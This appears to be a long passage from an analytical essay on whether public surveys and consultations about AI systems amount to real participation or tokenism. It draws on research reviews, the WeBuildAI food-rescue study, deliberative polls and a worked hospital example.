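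Delgado and colleagues value reflexivity as a way for researchers to understand and redirect their power, but write that it "may not be sufficient" given existing power structures. None of the 80 papers on participatory AI they analysed involved stakeholders early on in reflecting on the process or their own role in it, and none let stakeholders rule out AI as a solution. The latter is partly due to how they selected the papers, since a project whose participants had rejected AI would probably not have led to a paper about designing an AI system. Their selection less easily explains the lack of early reflection.

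Defenders can reply that reflexivity is necessary but not sufficient, and *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), an interview study on responsible AI, offers good evidence for the second half of that claim. One interviewee attributed the team's fieldwork and repeated revisions to the "luxury of time" at a research institute, while two others did not have that time. Another interviewee could refuse to share case data because their unit's role in protection gave them a mandate. Someone with the same scruples but no mandate might have had to hand the data over.

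Reflexivity may not always be necessary. A strong union can win changes from an employer that has never examined its own assumptions. But survey respondents seldom have such bargaining power, so they depend on the organiser's willingness to question itself, at least until it gives them some power. The benefits office could begin by asking a claimants' association to also answer the 17 questions about the office's survey, and publishing both sets of answers.

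## The charge of tokenism and the case for consultation

If the benefits office and a claimants' association both answered the 17 questions and the office published the results, readers could see where the two disagreed. The office could still build its model exactly as planned. Critics of surveys object mainly to this freedom to ignore the answers. They call surveys tokenism, meaning that people may speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say, and their argument has three steps.

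A survey gives the organiser evidence of having listened. The office can truthfully announce that it heard from 2,000 applicants, whatever it does with their forms. Arnstein, in a passage that Birhane and colleagues quote, wrote that participation without a redistribution of power "allows the powerholders to claim that all sides were considered". The guest post *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, on the OECD's AI site, describes a present-day version in which "We consulted the community" becomes a justification for deploying a system over which the community has no further authority.

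The survey also gives respondents no power. Delgado and colleagues report that some scholars call a design process "pseudo-participation" when people only choose among or evaluate options that someone else has defined. This fairly describes most questionnaires.

The last step in the argument is that a survey may displace stronger demands. Suppose the claimants' association asks for two seats on the team designing the model. An official with 2,000 completed surveys can reply that the office already knows what applicants think.

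The first two steps follow almost directly from how an ordinary survey works. The third is a claim about what would have happened without the survey, and the support for it is mostly theoretical. *From inclusion to illusion*, by Corsi, Melis and colleagues, summarises public policy research in which critics argue that participatory processes can avoid conflict and appease people, to the advantage of those in power. The New Haven meeting suggests the opposite, since a long history of empty exercises there led residents to demand control. But those residents already had an association and were meeting in person, whereas applicants who each fill in a form at home may never learn that others are angry too.

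### Participation-washing and co-optation

Sloane and colleagues warn against participation-washing, which means presenting weak or exploitative involvement as real participation to gain legitimacy. Corsi and colleagues relate it to ethics-washing, in which companies or public bodies use ethical language to improve their image rather than their conduct. The term "ethics-washing" comes from criticism of superficial environmental claims.

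Co-optation means that a powerful organisation takes over other people's participation and uses it for its own ends. If a claimants' association ran its own survey about confusing paperwork, and a software company used the results to sell automated decisions to benefits offices, that would be co-optation, even if the company described the survey accurately. Participation-washing involves a false description, as it would if the benefits office announced that applicants had "co-designed" its model. More honest labels would therefore prevent participation-washing but not co-optation.

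Both criticisms are older than AI. Birhane and colleagues cite the British practice of ruling African colonies through local chiefs, known as the "Dual Mandate", as an early example of co-optation. According to Sloane and colleagues, participation in international development was a way to overcome local resistance to aid schemes, and the consent of the communities concerned was "manufactured". In a 2001 book, Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari asked whether participation had become "the new tyranny". Birhane and colleagues say this line of criticism includes the complaint that participation pushes out more suitable ways of pursuing equity, which is an early form of the argument about displacement. They also reproduce a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates "to participate" from "I participate" to "you participate" and ends with "they profit".

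The comparison with colonial rule fits poorly for a voluntary online questionnaire about a chatbot, since people who ignore it lose very little. It fits the benefits office somewhat better, because applicants cannot take their claims elsewhere. But in both cases, the organiser can cite the respondents' participation to make its decision look more acceptable.

A company can also claim the legitimacy of a consultation in places where it consulted no one. Sloane and colleagues point out that consultation early in a product's development loses value as the company brings the product to new settings. If the office's supplier sold the model to a second city, it could advertise that 2,000 applicants had helped to shape the model, although none of them lived there.

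Whether a survey advertised as "public participation" counts as participation-washing depends partly on how participation is defined. Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* (2023) defines public participation as influence over a system's design and deployment, "including decision-making power". By that definition, almost every such survey is mislabelled. The OECD's *Taking action to achieve meaningful citizen participation* uses "citizen participation" more broadly, to include gathering evidence from citizens, so the label could be accurate under that usage. Even then, people who read that the public "participated" in designing a model will probably assume the public did more than fill in a form. An organiser can avoid the dispute by calling the survey a consultation.

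### What people could decide in published projects

The best-known evidence on practice comes from Delgado and colleagues, who coded 80 research papers describing participatory AI projects.

| Feature of the project | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| Researchers elicited preferences or values | 68 |
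| Researchers met the same people more than once | 18 |
| Participants could influence the model itself | 8 |
| The project aimed to let participants shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Community members took part throughout | 3 |
| Participants could rule out AI | 0 |

In the eight projects that opened the model itself to comment, people could discuss things like which features it used, what it should optimise, or where to set the decision threshold. For the benefits office, that threshold would be the confidence score at which the model refuses an applicant, which matters far more to most applicants than screen layout.

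Of the 68 projects that elicited preferences or values, 57 met their participants only once. If both counts of repeat contact use the same definition, 11 of these 68 projects went back to the same people, compared with seven of the 12 projects that did something other than collect preferences. The second group therefore seems much more likely to have gone back, although it includes only 12 projects.

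These figures cover all kinds of consultation, not just surveys. The 68 projects used interviews, role-playing and storyboards as well as questionnaires, and Delgado and colleagues do not count each method separately. A two-hour interview gives people more opportunity to object to the premise than a questionnaire does, so the figures for surveys alone might be worse.

Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023), in *Power and Public Participation in AI*, applied Arnstein's ladder to recent scholarship and reached a similar conclusion. Most of the work informed or consulted people rather than partnering with them or delegating control. They also found that the way papers were written often made it hard to tell how much power participants had. A reader who learns only that researchers "worked closely with residents" has to guess what the residents decided. The reader could overestimate or underestimate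 the residents' influence, though researchers have more reason to overstate participants' influence than to understate it.

The two reviews appeared at the same conference in October 2023 and may well cover some of the same papers, so they are not entirely independent. The OECD guest post mentions "a recent review of 80 participatory AI initiatives", which is almost certainly the one by Delgado and colleagues, so the post repeats their evidence without adding to it.

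A newer review, *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026), covers work that should be more favourable to participants. Lupetti and colleagues searched for papers on participatory AI published between January 2019 and July 2025 whose abstracts mentioned both design and justice, and narrowed 202 results down to 26. In ten of these, researchers and participants exchanged information to guide the design. Five attempted or advocated equitable partnerships, three described consultation, and one used participants as testers. Lupetti and colleagues call the first group the majority, but at ten out of 26 it is only the largest group. The 26 also include theoretical essays, among them Sloane and colleagues' critique, so not all 26 are projects. Still, five is a low number for papers selected for their focus on justice.

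Timing looks better in this group. Eighteen of the 26 papers concern the stage of defining the problem, when an objection can still change a project's direction. Yet participants rarely came from organisations that communities run themselves. Lupetti and colleagues consider such organisations essential because they let people contest a project, refuse it or negotiate over it. The main exception they give is in San Diego, where groups of residents organised, without being invited, to demand a role in designing and overseeing the city's technology.

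In Kallina and colleagues' 2025 interviews, management or a client still normally set the objectives, so ordinary commercial work shows no sign of having overtaken the research. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 coding on more recent projects, so it is impossible to say whether practice has improved a little since then, but the later studies suggest that it has not changed completely.

### Cost, incentives and secrecy in companies

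Between September 2022 and January 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts. The practitioners could name many participatory methods but had rarely used them. The outsiders they consulted were usually experts rather than members of the public.

Cost was one obstacle. A practitioner explained that a company has to "invest before you need something from people", and the benefits are hard to quantify. Another obstacle was that nobody in particular was in charge of participation, and employees who took it on got little recognition. Some were too burnt out to find colleagues who had tried the same thing. Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned, because the details might be commercially valuable or attract bad publicity. One interviewee remarked that five years of critical headlines about the industry had not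 affected share prices or revenue.

The same interviewee provided the most direct evidence for the first step of the charge. On one project, the company told the team to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The interviewee also described a mentality that treated having talked to some Black people, who said a product was fine, as proof that the company was being fair and responsible. This is one person's account of one large company, but it shows that what the critics worry about has happened in practice and that some employees share their concern.

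The sample was small and unusual. The Ada Lovelace Institute sent 47 personal invitations, and many of those who accepted were already interested in participation. They probably knew more about it than most of their colleagues, so their lack of examples suggests that companies were doing little, though secrecy could have hidden some projects from them. Since then, according to the OECD guest post, every major AI lab has begun some form of public consultation. If that is right, the interviews are now better evidence of why companies avoid sharing power than of whether they consult the public.

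The study also sorts the methods that interviewees mentioned into the three broad bands of Arnstein's ladder, and it puts surveys under "non-participation", one band lower than Arnstein did. The same table places audits and impact assessments under "citizen power", although an auditor can complete either without speaking to any citizens. Sorting methods by name does not work very well, because the power a method gives people depends on how an organiser uses it.

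Most interviewees were anxious to avoid tokenism. Many wanted to give participants real decisions to make but felt they lacked the time and money to do deeper involvement well. This is a problem for the critics, because employees who conclude that a modest consultation would only attract accusations of participation-washing may decide to consult nobody.

### Is something better than nothing?

Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, three of whom defended limited participation on these grounds. One admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but considered that better than nothing. Another spoke of doing whatever was possible, even if the result was rough and messy.

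The alternatives to asking the people affected strengthen the case for surveys. Delgado and colleagues found many teams using stand-ins. One interviewee had relied on policymakers to summarise what affected users were saying, and another recruited colleagues who seemed to resemble the intended users. A project on a health counselling bot used actors playing patients. A questionnaire is better than these substitutes in one obvious respect, because the answers come from the people concerned. The office would have learned more about irregular pay from 2,000 applicants than from a few employees imagining poverty.

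Delgado and colleagues reply that some participation may be worse than none. It can exploit participants, strengthen existing inequalities between them and the designers, or replace a better alternative. The first two dangers depend on how an organiser runs the survey, and the third on how likely the alternative was to happen.

A rough calculation makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose the office's survey would spare 50 applicants a year a wrongful refusal, and a panel of applicants with votes on the rules would spare 120. Suppose also that without the survey, pressure from claimants would have a one-in-four chance of forcing the office to create the panel, and that the survey would remove this pressure entirely. Skipping the survey would then spare an average of 30 applicants a year, so running it would be better. If the chance were one in two, skipping the survey would spare an average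 of 60, and running it would do more harm than good. The two options are equal when the chance is about 42% (50 ÷ 120).

In most organisations the chance of a voting panel is probably well below that, and a survey rarely removes all the pressure for one. A survey is therefore often better than nothing. But the organiser usually estimates the chance, and may be glad to avoid the panel. The calculation also counts only wrongful refusals and leaves out the value of applicants having a say for its own sake.

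Defending a survey as better than nothing lowers the standard, even when the defence is true. The charge was that the organiser keeps all the power while appearing to have shared it, and a useful survey doesn't change that. Delgado and colleagues recommend that a project state how much decision-making authority its participants will have, so that people can judge it by more than whether it was better than nothing.

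### Reach, burden and scale

Surveys reach people who would never come to a workshop. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees regretted starting with the people who were easy to contact, because the groups left out were the ones the project most wanted to help. Others recommended "lighter-weight methods" such as surveys for people less interested in continuing workshops. But they meant these as a way to follow up with participants, so their experience supports using surveys alongside deeper involvement more than as a replacement for it.

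Birhane and colleagues note that invitations to participate often miss people with low literacy, and a written form suits these people poorly. The benefits office might reach them by asking its questions over the telephone, though that would cost more. Reaching more people improves the evidence and makes it less likely that a few confident applicants speak for everyone, but it does not give any of them a share in the decision.

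Deeper participation can also burden the people it is supposed to help. Birhane and colleagues note that participants have to gather enough information to question a proposal and decide on it. Lupetti and colleagues report that researchers have warned of extra work and emotional strain. An applicant whom the office once wrongly refused might not want to relive that at a monthly meeting. Meetings are also expensive for organisers. The OECD guest post describes a crisis-reporting project in Malawi in which travel, translation and compensation for participants together cost more than a typical AI development budget.

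None of this justifies leaving every decision to the organiser. The office could ask applicants how much involvement they want instead of deciding that they are too busy. The office's mistakes also burden applicants, and someone who loses rent money because of a badly chosen threshold might have preferred to spend an evening discussing it beforehand.

Another defence of surveys rests on the size of some AI systems. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which developers build specialised products. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) accepts that training one can cost over a billion dollars, and that community projects cannot realistically overcome the barriers of money and scale. It cites Suresh and colleagues on a "participatory ceiling", a limit to how far any community can shape a model meant for almost every use. A large survey might then look like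 the only practical way to involve the public.

It would not get around the ceiling, though. People find it hard to give useful answers about a system with no particular purpose. One Ada Lovelace Institute interviewee recalled that a general discussion of AI models with members of the public lacked focus, and the company saw little use in it. Product teams got clear feedback more easily because they could say what they were building. Elmqvist and colleagues therefore concentrate on systems that developers adapt for a particular community or profession. At the benefits office, too, applicants could say much more about the software that assesses their claims than about the general model it might run on.

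The most convincing defence of consultation claims only that it gathers evidence. The OECD describes a category of everyday policymaking, in which officials deal with long-established subjects that affect well-defined groups. Citizens take part mainly to provide evidence as "experts by experience", and officials may legitimately aim for efficiency and speed as long as everyone has fair access. Finding out how often applicants' pay varies fits this description well, and a survey that promises only to collect such facts cannot fairly be accused of pretending to share power. This defence does not cover the office's whole project. Although benefits are a long-established subject, letting software judge claims is a new way of treating applicants, and asking about their pay does not show that they accept it.

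### Himmelreich's argument against democratising AI

So far, both sides have mostly assumed that people should have some power over the AI systems that affect them. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich questions this in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), which *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) summarises and disputes. He argues that participation needs a justification because it takes money and time and can lead to less well-informed decisions. It could be justified where an institution coerces people, pervasively affects their lives, or involves them in a system of cooperation.

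Himmelreich holds that AI meets none of these conditions. It creates no new kind of coercion and is coercive only in areas that were already coercive, such as courts and public administration. Its pervasive effects come from the social structures around it, and it neither creates nor extends systems of cooperation. Himmelreich accepts some democratic control of AI and favours a deliberative approach to governing it, but denies that more participation is necessarily better.

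Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because medicine, finance and the courts now depend on it so heavily that nobody in a modern society can opt out. They also argue that one cannot separate a system's effects from those of the surrounding society, because developers build values into the system, for instance when they define what counts as "fair". They do not answer the point about cooperation.

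Their second reply seems better than their first. Nobody can easily opt out of electricity either, and few people conclude from this that the public should help design power stations. But when the office's programmers set the confidence level at which the model refuses a claim, they make a new choice about how the state treats people. It would be odd to attribute the results entirely to social structures that already existed.

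The benefits office is a difficult example for Himmelreich because public administration already involves coercion. Himmelreich could answer that applicants deserve democratic control over the benefits system whether or not it uses AI. That seems right, and it suggests that their claim to a say comes more from their dependence on the office than from its use of AI. The argument against a general duty to involve the public is much stronger for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

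If Himmelreich is right, many developers have no duty to share power and can run surveys simply to learn something. The argument would excuse surveys from the standard without showing that they meet it. A company that accepts it can hardly then use its survey to claim that its product is democratically legitimate.

### Participation without teeth

Maas and Moreno Inglés criticize participation for usually changing too little. They draw on the idea of domination, which in political philosophy means being subject to someone else's arbitrary power, even if that person uses it kindly. The subjects of a benevolent dictator may live well, but nothing guarantees that the kindness will continue. Developers have this kind of power if they can exclude participants at any moment or choose which suggestions to consider.

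They admit that comparing developers to dictators may seem extreme, but the comparison explains what was wrong with the office's survey, even though the survey improved the income rule. Applicants got a change they needed but could not have insisted on it, and the office could change the rule back next year without asking them.

Their remedy is to give participation "teeth". The law would require an independent person or body, trained in involving stakeholders, to take part in the design process. That person or body would suggest whom to include and check that developers considered what people told them. Developers would have to disclose the input they received and how they used it, and participants could contest the result. By contrast, the preamble to the European Union's AI Act leaves the decision to the organisation, saying that providers should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant"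 and that those who deploy high-risk systems "could involve" them when assessing the impact.

But legal duties can turn into formalities. Sloane and colleagues describe how workshops can become performative when cities require them before approving a building project, with experts ignoring residents' recommendations. One of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees expected AI companies to look for ways around any regulation. An independent checker and a right to contest the outcome would make this harder, as long as the company did not choose the checker.

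Maas and Moreno Inglés also object that participation leaves economic power untouched. A company that listens to everybody still owns the data, the computers and the finished product. They cite a report that deals by companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft made up two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023. They want researchers to explore other forms of ownership, including worker-owned platforms and trusts that hold data for a community, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet found a clear route to a more democratic system.

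Nearly every participatory project falls short of this standard, including ones that give people a real veto over a product, so it would be unfair to single out surveys for failing it. A change of owner might not be enough either. The public already owns the benefits office, and applicants still had no way to challenge the model. They lacked an enforceable right to object, which the proposal for an independent checker comes closer to providing.

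### Surveys and democratic government

Some decisions should not be left to survey respondents, even if an organiser is willing to let them decide. Birhane and colleagues warn against private substitutes for democratic institutions because citizens in a democracy have rights, decision-makers who answer to them, and ultimate authority. Survey respondents have no such position, because an organiser selected them and can stop asking at any time. Corsi and colleagues add that critics doubt how well participatory bodies represent society's different interests and consider these bodies less accountable than elected politicians.

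This partly answers the complaint that surveys transfer no power. If a legislature has decided who is entitled to support, the office would be wrong to let 2,000 respondents overrule it. By the same reasoning, an organiser cannot treat a favourable result as a mandate. If a company maintains that its respondents have no authority to stop a product, it cannot consistently cite their approval as permission to release it.

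The office could answer much of the charge of tokenism with a few sentences at the top of its form. It could say that it has already decided to build the model, that it wants to know how applicants' incomes vary before it chooses an income rule, and that it will publish what it changes as a result. For anyone who objects to the model itself, it could name the elected official responsible for that decision and give their contact details. Filling in the form would still give applicants no power over the model, but the office would be open about that.

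## Survey designs that give respondents more power

A more honest form would still leave the benefits office as free to ignore applicants as before. To give respondents more power, an organiser has to give up some control, such as over the questions or the decision itself. It can also improve the conditions under which people answer, for instance by letting them talk to one another first. Each change fixes a different problem, and most have been tried.

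### Questions written with respondents

Tahaei and colleagues want researchers to write surveys with the communities they study. They cite earlier work on participatory survey design, including a cervical health survey from 2004 that Smith, Christopher and McCormick developed with Apsáalooke (Crow) women in Montana. Members of a community are likely to know which health questions people will find intrusive, so co-writing can make the answers more accurate. They can also add questions the organiser would rather avoid. Applicants who helped write the benefits office's form could have added a question about whether software should judge claims at all, but the office could still have ignored the replies.

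Workers on Turkopticon, the site that Birhane and colleagues mention, assess the requesters, so they don't depend on an organiser's goodwill in this way. A claimants' association could similarly survey its own members about the office's model and publish the results, though the office would not have to respond.

Respondents can also help set the rule for counting their answers. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a budgeting method in which participants first vote on how much of the money should follow individual votes, how much should depend on a project's expected impact in various fields, and how much each field should count. The organiser then can't pick the weights that give the most convenient result, although the participants did not design the formula itself.

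### Going back to the same people

Repeated surveys let an organiser follow public opinion, but respondents can revise their answers only if the same people are surveyed again. The best-documented AI project of this kind took place at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation, often by convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

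*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how 23 participants spent a year building an algorithm to recommend recipients for donations. The participants were three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, with a couple who took part together counted as one.

Participants first completed what was essentially a questionnaire. Each saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, described by factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation, and chose which should get the food. A program then estimated how much weight each person gave each factor, much as in the Moral Machine research. In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules. In a third, they compared the two models of their views without knowing which was which, and picked the one they thought was better. Of the 15 who got this far, ten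 chose the model the program had learned and five chose their own rule.

Participants who returned could correct themselves, whereas a one-time survey would have kept their first answers. One volunteer had sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones, then decided while writing a rule that size should not matter. Thirteen participants answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models.

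But eight of the 23 left after the early sessions because their schedules or jobs changed. *The Right to AI* (2025) also warns that people may tire of repeated consultations that produce nothing tangible. Paying participants was a smaller obstacle. At $10 an hour for sessions of about an hour each, the payments probably totaled no more than about $1,000. The main cost would have been paying for the researchers' time.

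### Models that vote

When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings by the Borda rule, which gives each recipient points according to its position:

*points from one model = number of recipients − position in that model's ranking*

With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. If one model ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then B wins with three points, against two for A and one for C.

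The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, a choice about power that respondents are not usually offered. All but one thought the groups should have different weights, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's employees, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. There were only three employees, so each had about 15 votes out of 100, while each person from a recipient organisation had three. Participants gave employees the most weight because they thought employees knew the whole operation.

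The clients who eat the food need it most, but they had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally did not know how the food reached them and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients later.

Participants generally thought the process made the algorithm fairer, and they trusted the charity more. One volunteer trusted it less after discovering that the employees' models gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors she cared about most. An ordinary survey would probably not have shown her this.

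Lee and colleagues then tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had already allocated in 2018.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 is equal, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
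| Median distance per donation | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

These results are good, but participation may not fully explain them. Choosing recipients at random was even more equal, with an inequality score of 32. The study also compared the participants' algorithm with busy dispatchers rather than with an algorithm that the charity's staff had designed alone. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that participants' values affected the recommendations, because dispatchers' choices had roughly followed the poverty rates of recipients in general.

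### What the charity adopted

Even in the original design, the votes were only advisory. The system showed a dispatcher the top 12 recipients, and the dispatcher made the decision. Nearly all the participants liked this, partly because a dispatcher might know things the algorithm did not account for.

The tool the charity later adopted uses less of the participants' work. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of research with Lee and came out after October 2023. The tool removes recipients that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or have not received a donation for a while. The account mentions no votes or individual models. The ranking leaves out food insecurity because the data have gaps in some areas the platform serves.

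Distance and time since the last donation are similar to the two factors that employees weighted most heavily in 2019. The factors that worried the dissenting volunteer were the ones left out. Missing data may fully explain why, but participants had no power to insist on a different solution.

The tool may still have helped. Ridge reports in *People Over Algorithms* that the number of donations has doubled since the launch at the quarter of sites that received the fewest. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, because sites selected for an unusually low count tend to do better afterwards.

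There seems to be no published evidence that the participants' models ever voted on a live donation. *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a lecture by one of the original researchers, still presents the results from historical data. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that a similar vote could govern AI systems assembled from many people's models, but says that its own systems were run centrally. WeBuildAI shows that respondents' answers can run an algorithm directly, but not that an organisation will keep using one that works this way.

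### Discussion before answering

People can rank options many times and still be unable to say what they want. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) examines San Francisco's system for assigning children to schools. Parents could rank any of 72 elementary schools, and the algorithm was designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, a request that no ranking of existing schools could express. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated. The district voted in 2018 to redesign the system.

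Robertson and Salehi think that collecting preferences can work well where people have fairly equal power and resources, but that public discussion should also help decide what people rank. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers a questionnaire, discusses the issues, and then answers again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the late 1980s, and organisers have used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Democracy Technologies.

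Technology companies have begun to pay attention to deliberative polling. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) describes a poll in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how chatbots should treat their users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in the full results that participants rated the event highly and that some opinions changed after discussion. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists Microsoft, PayPal, Oracle, Cohere and DoorDash as partners. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) announced that more companies would join the next round.

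Deliberative polls can also be about laws. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about proposals in Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that the organisers compared the results with control groups. This helps to separate the effect of discussion from the kind of instability seen in the kidney experiment.

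Discussion could have fixed the flaw in OpenAI's question about tailored political content, but it does not change who sets the agenda. One guiding question in the 2025 forum was where users see the most value in AI agents, which assumes that they see some. Small groups are also still easily overlooked. If 2% of people have lost money because of an agent's mistake, about ten of the 503 participants would have had that experience.

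### Who interprets the answers

Respondents know things about their answers that an analyst doesn't. In WeBuildAI, a man who ran a shelter and food pantry could choose between a learned model that predicted 90% of his answers and a rule of his own that predicted 76%. He chose his own rule because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case reactions, whereas an analyst looking only at accuracy would have chosen the learned model.

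Seeing the volunteers' models also corrected a mistake by the charity's employees, who had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. One employee wondered whether she had mainly been hearing from those who complained. But each session in which a participant compared two models took 60 to 90 minutes, so an organiser with 1,000 respondents would have to ask a smaller group to check the findings on everyone's behalf.

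An AI interviewer can ask thousands of people to explain their answers and follow up on what they say. Anthropic used one to interview 1,250 professionals. A parent in San Francisco could have told such an interviewer that she wanted a better school nearby. This lets people give answers that fixed options leave out, but the organiser still writes the chatbot's instructions and decides how to summarise the conversations and what to do about them.

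Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* accepts that chatbots can supplement human interviewers when written chat suits the participants. It says organisers should tell people they are talking to an AI system, offer a human interviewer instead, and not use chatbots for highly sensitive subjects such as violence or mental health. It adds that a language model may summarise the common themes, but analysis takes human judgement to recognise when an unusual comment is important. It also warns that large survey platforms can help a host display "evidence" of broad agreement with its own ideas.

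412 Food Rescue now uses a language model to sort the more than 1,800 comments a year that volunteers leave after trips. Raman, Tang and colleagues report in *RescueLens* that the model found 96% of the comments describing a problem, and that 71% of the comments it flagged did describe one. Staff can then decide which donors or recipients to contact. The model looks for seven kinds of problem, such as a closed pantry or wrong directions, because the researchers left out categories that would not affect what staff did. This is sensible for fixing deliveries, but a comment that more food should go to poor neighbourhoods would fit none of the seven. If the charity wanted volunteers to influence its priorities, it could let a few of them read the comments and write their own summary.

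### Replies and promises

Publishing a reply to every main finding would stop an organiser from mentioning only the convenient ones. Meta has moved some way towards this. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that Meta will disclose more about how it uses the results. The lab will also hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to explain the findings and Meta's response. This explanation comes late for the earliest participants, but most survey respondents never receive one.

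An organiser that has to reply to a survey's main findings can still refuse everything, provided it gives reasons. If it also decides which findings are "main", it can leave out the awkward ones, so respondents should at least be able to add to the list.

Survey organisers can use the answers however they like unless they make a promise beforehand. Such promises are hard to find in AI. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes public feedback as a complement to what the company hears from experts and others, which commits it to very little. Mongolia goes further in one respect, because a 2017 law requires a deliberative poll before parliament considers a constitutional amendment. Deliberative polling has played a part in changing the country's constitution, but legislators don't have to follow the results.

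Promising to obey a survey's result is also risky, because the organiser is bound by it even if the question was bad. An organiser can reduce this risk by letting people discuss the question first and stating in advance which options are safe enough to put to a vote.

### Reworking a hospital's survey

Suppose a hospital plans to use a model in its emergency department to estimate how long each patient can safely wait. The hospital sends 1,000 recent patients a ten-minute questionnaire, mostly about how comfortable they are with AI and how staff should explain it. Most say they are fairly comfortable, and the hospital mentions this in a press release. The survey takes six weeks and costs £3,700 if the hospital pays each patient £2.50 and uses 40 hours of staff time at £30 an hour.

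In a stronger version, the hospital would start by stating publicly what it has not yet decided. Local patient groups would choose a panel of 12, including people whom staff had wrongly told to wait. The panel would write the questionnaire with a specialist and could ask whether the hospital should use a model at all. Patients could answer on paper, by telephone or in a chatbot interview, and anyone who preferred a human interviewer could have one.

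Then 60 of the respondents would spend a day with clinicians and critics of the model. Suppose clinicians would accept either of two settings. With the first, the model wrongly classifies ten in every 1,000 urgent patients as able to wait, and other patients wait three hours on average. With the second, it makes this mistake five times in 1,000, but other patients wait four hours. Patients are well placed to judge whether fewer of these errors are worth the extra hour. The hospital would promise to adopt whichever setting the group chooses, to shelve the model for a year if most of the group rejects it, and to reply publicly within 60 days to every finding the group lists.

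| Decision | Ordinary survey | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use a model | Hospital board | Hospital board, but the group of 60 can delay it for a year |
| What to ask | Project team | Patient panel, with a specialist's help |
| What the answers mean | Project team | Project team, with corrections or a published dissent from the panel |
| Which settings are safe enough | Clinicians | Clinicians |
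| Which safe setting to use | Supplier and project team | The group of 60, by vote |
| Whether to continue after six months | Hospital board | Hospital board, after replying publicly to the panel |

At £15 an hour, ten hours from each panel member would cost £1,800, and a six-hour day for 60 people would cost £5,400. The questionnaire fees would still be £2,500. If travel, rooms, interpreters and facilitators cost £6,400 and 300 hours of staff time cost £9,000, the total would be £25,100, nearly seven times the cost of the ordinary survey. The work would take about seven months, and patients would give almost 650 hours instead of about 170.

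These are rough estimates, but most of the extra cost is for meetings and staff. The promises transfer the most power and cost very little. A hospital with only £4,000 could keep its short questionnaire, add the choice between the two settings, and promise to follow the majority. People would answer with less information than they would have after a day's discussion, so this would suit a simple choice better than a complicated one.

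The stronger version also has weaknesses. The 60 people would answer to nobody, and future patients might dislike what they chose. Panel members could grow close to the staff they are supposed to question. The board could break its promises, so including the right to delay and the six-month review in the supplier's contract would help.

### How much credit the survey deserves

When people can do more than fill in the form, for instance by rewriting it or voting after a discussion, the survey is one part of a larger process. One way to judge what each part contributes is to imagine removing it. The hospital's panel and discussion group would still have their powers without the questionnaire, but they would know much less about the other patients. Without the panel, the discussion and the promises, the hospital could ignore all 1,000 completed forms. In this case the survey lets the process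 reach many people, but patients' power comes mostly from the promises.

In the cheaper version, respondents decide the setting through their answers to the questionnaire. The survey works as a ballot and deserves credit for that, even though the promise made it binding. WeBuildAI falls somewhere between the two. It ranked recipients using participants' answers, without an analyst choosing which answers to use, but a dispatcher could overrule the ranking.

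Organisers should describe these contributions separately. After the longer process, the hospital could accurately report that 1,000 patients answered a survey, 12 helped to write it, and 60 chose the setting. If it said that 1,000 patients had decided how the model would work, it would be crediting 940 of them with a decision they did not make.
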